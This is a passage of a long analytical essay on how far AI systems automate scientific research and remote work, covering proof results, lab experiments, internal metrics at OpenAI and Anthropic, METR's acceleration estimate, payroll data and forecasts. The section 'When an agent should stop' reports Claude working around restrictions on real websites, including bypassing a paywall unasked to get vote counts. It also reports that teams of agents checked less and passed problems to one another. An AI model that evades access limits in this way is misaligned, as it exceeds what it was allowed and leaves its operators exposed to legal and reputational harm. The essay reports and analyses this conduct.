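People chose the disease and did all the physical work, while Robin produced the hypotheses, the experimental plans and the analysis. Robin therefore completed a cycle of proposing, testing and revising, which takes more than a single correct guess. The experiments confirmed an effect on cells, but only a trial in patients could show whether ripasudil protects sight.

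Robots can do some of the physical work too. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 mixtures, receiving the measurements and trying again each time. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best. This is probably the closest of these cases to TasteVal, where models also had a score to guide them and plenty of attempts. The experiments covered only one protein, and people still had to help with the laboratory procedures.

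| Proposal | What experiments confirmed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| KIRA6 for leukemia | It slows the growth of leukemia cells | Whether it is safe and works in patients |
| How DNA spreads between bacteria | The hypothesis matches Penadés's experiments | How much the system owed to the 2023 paper |
| Ripasudil for macular degeneration | It helps eye cells clear debris | Whether it preserves sight |
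| Cheaper protein production | A 40% lower cost for one protein | Whether the mixtures suit other proteins |

### Errors and independent checks

Separate checks of complete reports give a better idea of how often such systems are wrong. Kosmos, a successor to Robin, can work for up to 12 hours on a data set, reading papers and writing code. For *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues had independent scientists check statements from its reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. About 86% of statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were about 82% of those based on the literature, but only about 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. The reports therefore take a lot of work to use, because the interpretations are the most interesting statements and the ones that most need checking.

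The Japanese company Sakana has tried to automate entire papers in machine learning, where the experiments are computer programs. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team submitted three machine-written papers to a conference workshop, with the organizers' permission. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed. The team had picked the three papers from a larger number, and workshops accept a much higher share of papers than main conferences do. Sakana judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

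A harsher independent evaluation of the first version, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), found that 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also classified well-known techniques as new. Models now write much better code, so coding errors have surely become less of a problem, but better code wouldn't help the system recognize what a field already knows.

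An older example from materials science shows why outside checks are necessary. In 2023 a team in Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by machine learning, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Its software used X-ray measurements to decide whether each attempt had worked. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The robots had made real substances, but the error was in interpreting the results. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index later failed in a similar way, by approving work it couldn't examine properly.

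### New ideas and unknown failure rates

The mathematical results refute the claim that language models can't produce deep new ideas. One example would be enough, and there are now several, on problems that excellent mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so the claim can't be defended by saying that the models only recombined existing mathematics. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The hard part was knowing which pieces of that work belonged together, which is close to what Fodor meant by isotropy. For example, theta lifts connected a method for counting points in one setting to prime numbers, though nothing in the statement of the problem mentions theta lifts.

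The same results are weak evidence of how often a model will succeed, because companies announce proofs but have less reason to announce the problems on which a model worked for a week and got nowhere. A model with a 50% success rate would be expected to solve ten problems in 20 attempts, and a model with a 1% success rate would be expected to solve ten in 1,000. An employer or university deciding whether to rely on a model would want to know its success rate as well as the number of problems it solved.

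Some evidence suggests that AI's successes aren't just the problems, out of a very large number, that happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that one could once suspect this of the famous problems AI had solved. The Riemann hypothesis is hard to explain this way, because people had named it in advance as a sign of advanced AI more often than any other problem. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one around 2035.

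Another sign is that two companies solved the same problem on the same day. The determinant and the permanent are both sums computed from a square table of numbers, except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms. A computer can find the determinant quickly, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no similarly short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. According to Aaronson, Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and later that day OpenAI released one that used similar methods and gave a slightly weaker bound. Two flukes within hours would be unlikely, although the companies may have been working on many of the same problems.

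OpenAI released 377 results in October. Torres cites Quanta's report that most of them came from a single prompt, so these models often needed far less guidance than Alpöge gave. The release would be more informative if OpenAI had also listed the problems its models failed to solve. Getting 377 results from 500 problems would mean that AI can already do much of a research mathematician's proving, while getting them from 50,000 would mean that a model is worth running on any open problem but will usually fail.

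The successes are also concentrated where results are easy to check. A model can discard a thousand bad proofs as long as it finds one that Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts. A laboratory can't test a thousand bad drugs so easily, and a historian or an economist may never find out clearly whether they are right. This is probably a large part of why the mathematical results are so much deeper than the laboratory ones, though physical experiments also take time and the published laboratory systems often used older models.

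None of the cases covers the whole research cycle. In mathematics, AI systems have formed the strategy, carried it out, corrected it and in some cases written it up, but people supplied the question. Robin did much of the thinking between the choice of disease and the final analysis, but it could not do physical experiments. The automated laboratory could do some physical work, but someone else had reduced its goal to one number. A system that combined all these abilities would still have to decide which problems were worth studying, such as which disease or which property of primes.

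To measure the success rate fairly, mathematicians would first publish a list of 200 open questions of different ages and levels of fame. Every model would get the same budget for each question and no human guidance, and all failures would be published. In biology, a system and a group of experienced scientists would each propose 50 hypotheses, and an independent laboratory would test all 100 without knowing who had proposed which. A third trial would test how well the system chooses questions. It would pick its own problems in a field, and specialists would judge a few years later whether anyone had found the answers useful.

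## What agents do inside companies and what labor data show

OpenAI publishes something close to this kind of success rate for its own research. Its staff give agents real work every day, and the company estimates how much of it the agents finish, so the estimate takes failures into account. The latest figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

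EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Putting both rows into METR's formula gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but both estimates are far below the working week that METR's tests give for recent models. Naam found a gap in the same direction. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's stricter rule, which doesn't count a task as unaided if a researcher steps in even once to correct a wrong turn.

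An AI system also grades the tasks. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) described an "agentic classifier" that decided whether each task had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier couldn't decide on 30 tasks out of 100 and counted 32 of the other 70 as successes, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so this example shows only how much such a rule could affect the results.

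Research code produces test results and error messages that OpenAI's classifier can read, so its task is easier than that of the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, which was too lenient. The classifier could still accept an experiment that ran properly but measured the wrong thing. Researchers could grade a random sample of the same sessions to find out how often this happens.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, so it can rise for the same agent even as less work is automated. For example, a researcher might have 100 three-hour tasks, with 40 that the agent completes 80% of the time and 60 that it completes 20% of the time. If the researcher hands over all 100, the agent finishes 44 on average, a success rate of 44%. If the researcher hands over only the 40 easier tasks, the success rate is 80%, but the agent finishes only 32.

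OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in success rate since March could reflect better agents, better choices of task, or both. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement in the agents. By August, researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks than in January, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a few hundred tasks saved from March.

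Success rates varied even more by type of work than by task length. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to fit a large system that other people keep changing, so agents can fail at it even though programming is supposed to be what language models do best. A change could pass its tests and still slow the system down. An agent monitoring a training run usually has a stream of measurements and a fairly clear idea of what counts as a problem.

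### A research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The words "under human direction" matter because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report needed at least one intervention. Human interns need help too, so the name "intern" is reasonable. But a company that hires an intern also needs someone to supervise them, and a system has to deliver a finished job to meet the remote worker standard.

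By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Four agents that each spend eight hours on a failed approach use four agent-workdays and may produce nothing, so Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure by describing it as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which also notes that the amount of agent activity doesn't show the quality of the work.

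A better sign of useful work is that OpenAI's researchers ask their colleagues for less technical help. Posts in one of the main internal support channels declined during 2026, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel where people answer them. Attendance also fell at the office hours where several teams helped with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents now seem to answer many of the questions that used to take up part of somebody's job.

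Agents do much less of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

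OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These answers may be unreliable, because the trade was hypothetical and developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up. Still, they suggest that the agents are useful to people who know the agents' faults well.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

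Anthropic instead measures delegation by how much work Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long they would take people. Claude itself produces some of the ratings, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's classifier.

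Staff opinions are a poor measure of whether AI can automate research. Anthropic used an internal survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of doing so. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the survey provided little evidence for it because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff had much more to work with. Over eleven weeks they conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main calculation. It uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and amounts to a ratio:

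$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year, March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

Anthropic's models improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

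METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace had risen from 1 to 2, for example, then on a simple reading AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of the other causes, though it thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The 80% is a judgment by people who saw the data, since there was no comparison with Anthropic working without Claude.

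Even if the figure is right, it measures how much AI assists people, not whether it can replace them. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The index consists of benchmarks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

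Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment for the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes wishful analysis less likely.

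Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. All these figures come from inside Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm METR's result.

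Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had earlier called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic's new assessment showed that the company had crossed it. Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and citing it as an observation that Claude can do research unaided would be a mistake.

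### When an agent should stop

Employers also care about how a worker responds to obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

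Bot Mutiny summarizes an Axios report about one such workaround. During an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to get vote counts from the state of Georgia. The data were totals rather than individual voters' records, and the statistics may have been good.

But a junior analyst who did this would be in trouble. The agent solved the technical problem but missed the reasons not to get around the fee, which an analyst is expected to recognize even though the assignment probably won't mention them. The fee exists because the state wants to charge for the data, the company can afford it, avoiding it could cause legal and public embarrassment, and a manager can approve the payment in five minutes. This is isotropy in Fodor's sense, since facts about the law and the company's reputation are relevant to a table of numbers.

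The agent may also have considered those reasons and given them too little weight. Training that rewards finished tasks would encourage this, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. The remedy would then be different training rather than a more intelligent model. Until the training changes, someone at the company has to watch the agent or restrict what it can access either way.

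People also work around restrictions, for example by sharing passwords or ignoring approval rules when a deadline is close. A collection of cases can't establish that agents do this more often than people. An employer would need to compare the number of violations per thousand assignments for agents and for new employees doing similar work.

Companies increasingly run agents in groups. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent, even though extra agents are sometimes added to catch mistakes, as the critic was on the Remote Labor Index. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on to someone else. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility,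 the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will act.

Letting the agents chat as a group or criticize each other's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Competent managers do these things with people, so the weakness looks fairly easy to reduce. The weakness also means that a good result from one agent doesn't guarantee a good result from ten copies of it. An employee who notices that a client's figures are wrong and leaves the problem to a colleague has failed at the job, even if they could easily have checked the figures.

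### What payrolls show

If agents were already replacing large numbers of people who work on computers, employment should be falling in the occupations where AI can do the most. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tests this with records from the payroll company ADP. The sample has 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The lab divides more than 730 occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, a score for how much of the work language models could help with. From then until April 2026, employment changed at these annual rates:

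| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

Over almost three and a half years, 1,000 jobs would shrink to about 875 at −3.8% a year and grow to about 1,070 at +2.0%. The decline among the youngest workers, including software developers and customer service staff, is large but hardly affects total employment because there are few such workers. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38.3%. If young people were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 3% of jobs were in both groups, and losing an eighth of those would lower total employment by about a third of a percent.

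The lab separated occupations where users mostly delegate whole tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young workers' employment did worse in occupations with more delegation but showed no clear relationship with collaboration. We would expect this pattern if AI were taking over some of their work.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the decline. The lab cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. That is fairly direct evidence that AI contributed. But Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, where it was unrelated to whether a worker's firm encouraged the use of AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the drop in junior hiring, although the original ADP study's results held up after accounting for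 remote work. Tucker found that some of the decline may have started before ChatGPT. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in a national survey, which is compatible with a real effect on a small group.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though it's unclear how much. Even a large effect wouldn't show that agents meet the remote worker standard. Suppose a manager has four junior analysts and AI takes over a quarter of their work. The manager can do without the next hire, even though no agent has done an analyst's whole job. Young workers would be affected first because an agent resembles a capable newcomer and can't easily replace someone who knows the clients.

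The lab also follows 12 national indicators of economic growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence, and two strong evidence. One of those two is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, but it had been rising long before language models, so its rise isn't very persuasive evidence. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital, showed no break from its recent growth.

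### Why jobs may change more slowly than ability

The payroll data stop in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Agents available in April completed few of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so there was little reason to expect mass replacement of workers by then. The sample also includes only firms that were present for the full five years, so it would exclude a new company that used agents where an older competitor employed people.

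Adoption takes time as well. A firm that wants an agent to handle its payroll has to give it access to private records, decide who approves the results, and work out who is liable for a mistake. The lab's surveys show that AI use at work has generally risen, though some recent ones show a decline. Many of these users are probably asking a chatbot for help with an email, which doesn't change how many people their employers need.

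Then there is the cost of failure. Suppose a task costs $h$ if a person does it, an agent costs $a$ and checking the result costs $k$. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and a person redoes the failures, handing over the task saves money when

$$a + k + (1-p)h < h, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a+k}{h}.$$

For a three-hour task at $100 an hour, $30 for the agent and 45 minutes of checking, the agent has to succeed more than 35% of the time. Using OpenAI's three success rates purely as examples gives these expected costs, compared with $300 for a person:

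| Success rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 79% | $168 |
| 46% | $267 |
| 25% | $330 |

Making the agent free would save only $30 per task, so mistakes that the check misses matter much more. If one task in 50 contained a hidden error that cost the firm $10,000, the average cost per task would rise by $200, and even the 79% agent would not be worth using. Hidden errors can therefore keep firms from adopting an agent that usually does good work, and the workarounds that Anthropic described are the sort of error an employer would worry about.

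Lower costs don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, either. If AI cut the human hours in each audit by 30% and clients responded by ordering 50% more audits, auditors would work 5% more hours in total. The lab acknowledges that its exposure scores don't account for such growth in demand. Johnston and Makridis, whom it also cites, found that exposure to AI was associated with higher employment across sectors of the US economy through 2024.

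Slow change in employment is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks ability. OpenAI's research organization provides better evidence, because slow adoption and high prices limit its use of AI much less. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and few employers would pay that to assist an office worker. OpenAI was still adding people, and new hires were one reason its safety research grew. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, partly because the agents' judgment was limited, as researchers complained, and partly because OpenAI wants people to keep control of AI research even when agents become able to direct it.

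## Forecasts of remote work and research automation

People still direct the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and forecasters disagree about how long that will last. Some expect AI systems to take over within about a year, while others have said it will take more than ten. Forecasters typically take a measurement that has been rising, extend the trend, and assume that AI systems will be able to do the job once the measurement reaches a certain level, and they can go wrong at each step.

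### Extending the time horizon

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If the best agents now have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the number of doublings still needed to reach a working year is

$$\log_2 \frac{2000}{40} \approx 5.6.$$

At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, this takes about 20 months. Counting from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, agents would get there around May 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 40 months. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption in the first row:

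| Assumption | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every seven months | 40 | Around January 2030 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 16 | January 2028 |
| The job requires 80% success, not 50% | 29 | Early 2029 |
| The horizon on real work is 33 times shorter | 38 | Late 2029 |

The third row is included because the doubling time has been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave it as 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. The fourth row uses the same illustrative slope as the earlier example of an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The fifth uses Naam's estimate of the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal ones.

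The projection also makes several assumptions that the table leaves alone:

1. METR's guesses about how long people would take on its longest tasks are roughly right.
2. Going from a week to a year is no harder for an agent than going from 48 minutes to a week, which is also a 50-fold increase.
3. Progress on software tasks carries over to other work.
4. An agent that can finish a 2,000-hour project can also hold a job for a year.

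The last is especially doubtful. A year in most jobs consists of hundreds of smaller tasks, done for people who expect the worker to remember the previous ones. But the horizon for some kinds of work may already exceed 2,000 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. That was in early 2026, when METR's horizon for the best model was about 12 hours.

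Professional forecasters have the same trouble choosing a threshold. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes regular forecasts, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

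Forecasts depend heavily on the time horizon an automated coder is assumed to need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He now estimates that horizons double every four months, and at that rate the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project explains that its own forecasters differ about how reliable an automated coder must be and how to count the length of a task that many people do in parallel.

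### Extending the automation rate

The Remote Labor Index leads to an earlier date. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. A percentage can't keep multiplying forever, so a common choice is a logistic curve, on which the odds of success grow by a constant factor. A rate of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, and 15.8% means odds of about 1 to 5.3, so the odds grew 7.3-fold. Reaching even odds requires another 5.3-fold increase:

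$$8 \times \frac{\ln 5.3}{\ln 7.3} \approx 6.7 \text{ months}.$$

This would put the best agents at 50% in early 2027. But the date depends heavily on Claude Fable 5's score. Without it, the best score in the same batch would have been Opus 4.8's 8.33%, and the same calculation would give about 15 months instead of seven. A straight line through 2.5% and 15.8% would take 21 months to reach 50%.

The calculation assumes that the curve continues to 100%. A curve that levels off at 40% would fit the two points equally well, and progress might follow it if agents learned to do the programming and writing projects but never the architecture and animation. The calculation also assumes that the whole rise came from progress in AI, although the test setup improved too. If the better setup produced half of the rise in the log-odds, and nobody finds similar improvements again, the wait doubles to about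 13 months.

The next scores will test the projection, since the results up to July 2026 don't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The best system should reach about 39% by November on the steep curve, or about 17% on the curve without Fable 5. Epoch AI found in November that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met its standard for employees, which is a reason to doubt the higher figure, though Epoch's tasks are quite different.

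Even a 50% success rate would fall well short of the remote worker standard, because the client would still need to find out which projects had succeeded.

### Extending the pace of AI research

Several of the shortest forecasts start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A doubling sounds modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers themselves must be working much faster than that. She was giving her own opinion, not METR's, and had not seen the unredacted report. Her argument goes roughly like this:

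1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must speed up by more than the total does. Suppose algorithms normally supply a share $s$ of the improvement. To double the total, they have to advance $x$ times as fast, where $(1-s) + sx = 2$. If $s$ is one half, $x$ is 3, and if $s$ is two thirds, $x$ is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
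2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computing}}$. With computing unchanged, labor has to increase by $x^2$, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor, perhaps ten times as much.

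Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up. If better models keep speeding up the researchers who build the next ones, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have changed their minds too quickly. One objection to the second step is that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR didn't rule out that Anthropic had done so. In Cotra's formula, doubling that computing power halves the labor required, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times.

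He also doubts the staff polls. By his calculation, if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of them rather than give up its best models. OpenAI's researchers said what they would give up to keep their agents, such as 40% of their team's staff, and he converts their answers into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The conversion is rough, because OpenAI asked about the advantage over GPT-5.2 rather than over having no AI, and because the answers come from OpenAI rather than Anthropic. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows how poorly anyone outside these companies can measure the speed-up, on which Cotra's forecast depends.

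The AI Futures Project also treated METR's report as its most important new evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a superhuman AI researcher as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They tried several methods:

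| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing software speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
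| The group's full model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company over the same year or so. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now thinks has occurred. The model therefore probably has a flaw, which Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't identify. Selecting the simulations that match the new figure doesn't fix that flaw.

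The definition also does not require AI to do research without people. A company might prefer automated researchers to an all-human team but still get better results by keeping some people. The group's other milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is closer to the remote worker standard because such a system could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

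### The range of current forecasts

On November 25, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. His forecast is considerably more cautious than the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%, which is for AI that beats the top experts in nearly every field, a much harder milestone than matching a typical person.

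Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, reportedly said in October that he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. A system could keep a company's books, and perhaps run many useful experiments, long before it passed that test.

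Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project is a little too confident about 2027. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a prominent doubter in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, November 6, 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 10 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
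| Lifland and colleagues, November 10 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 18 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli, November 22 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 |
| Legg, November 25 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
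| Patel, November | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and OpenAI has not stated a probability of meeting it. The company also has a reason to set an ambitious date, since it has to attract staff and investors.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, forecast the pace of social change and give no date for any particular system. They consider AI transformative, but expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly it transforms society. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time to do so. Even if a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, they could still be right about how quickly accounting firms change.

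### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts from 2025 underestimated what AI would be able to do by now. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Its members include AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

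| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
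| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

AI researchers also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis was about 2054. Think Fast similarly underestimated how soon models would improve at tasks they do without writing out their reasoning. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached a level that the paper had predicted for around the end of the decade.

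Todd attributes one of his own errors to not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, as it is on a logistic curve. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two percentage points and adds another two for the next period will predict far too little progress.

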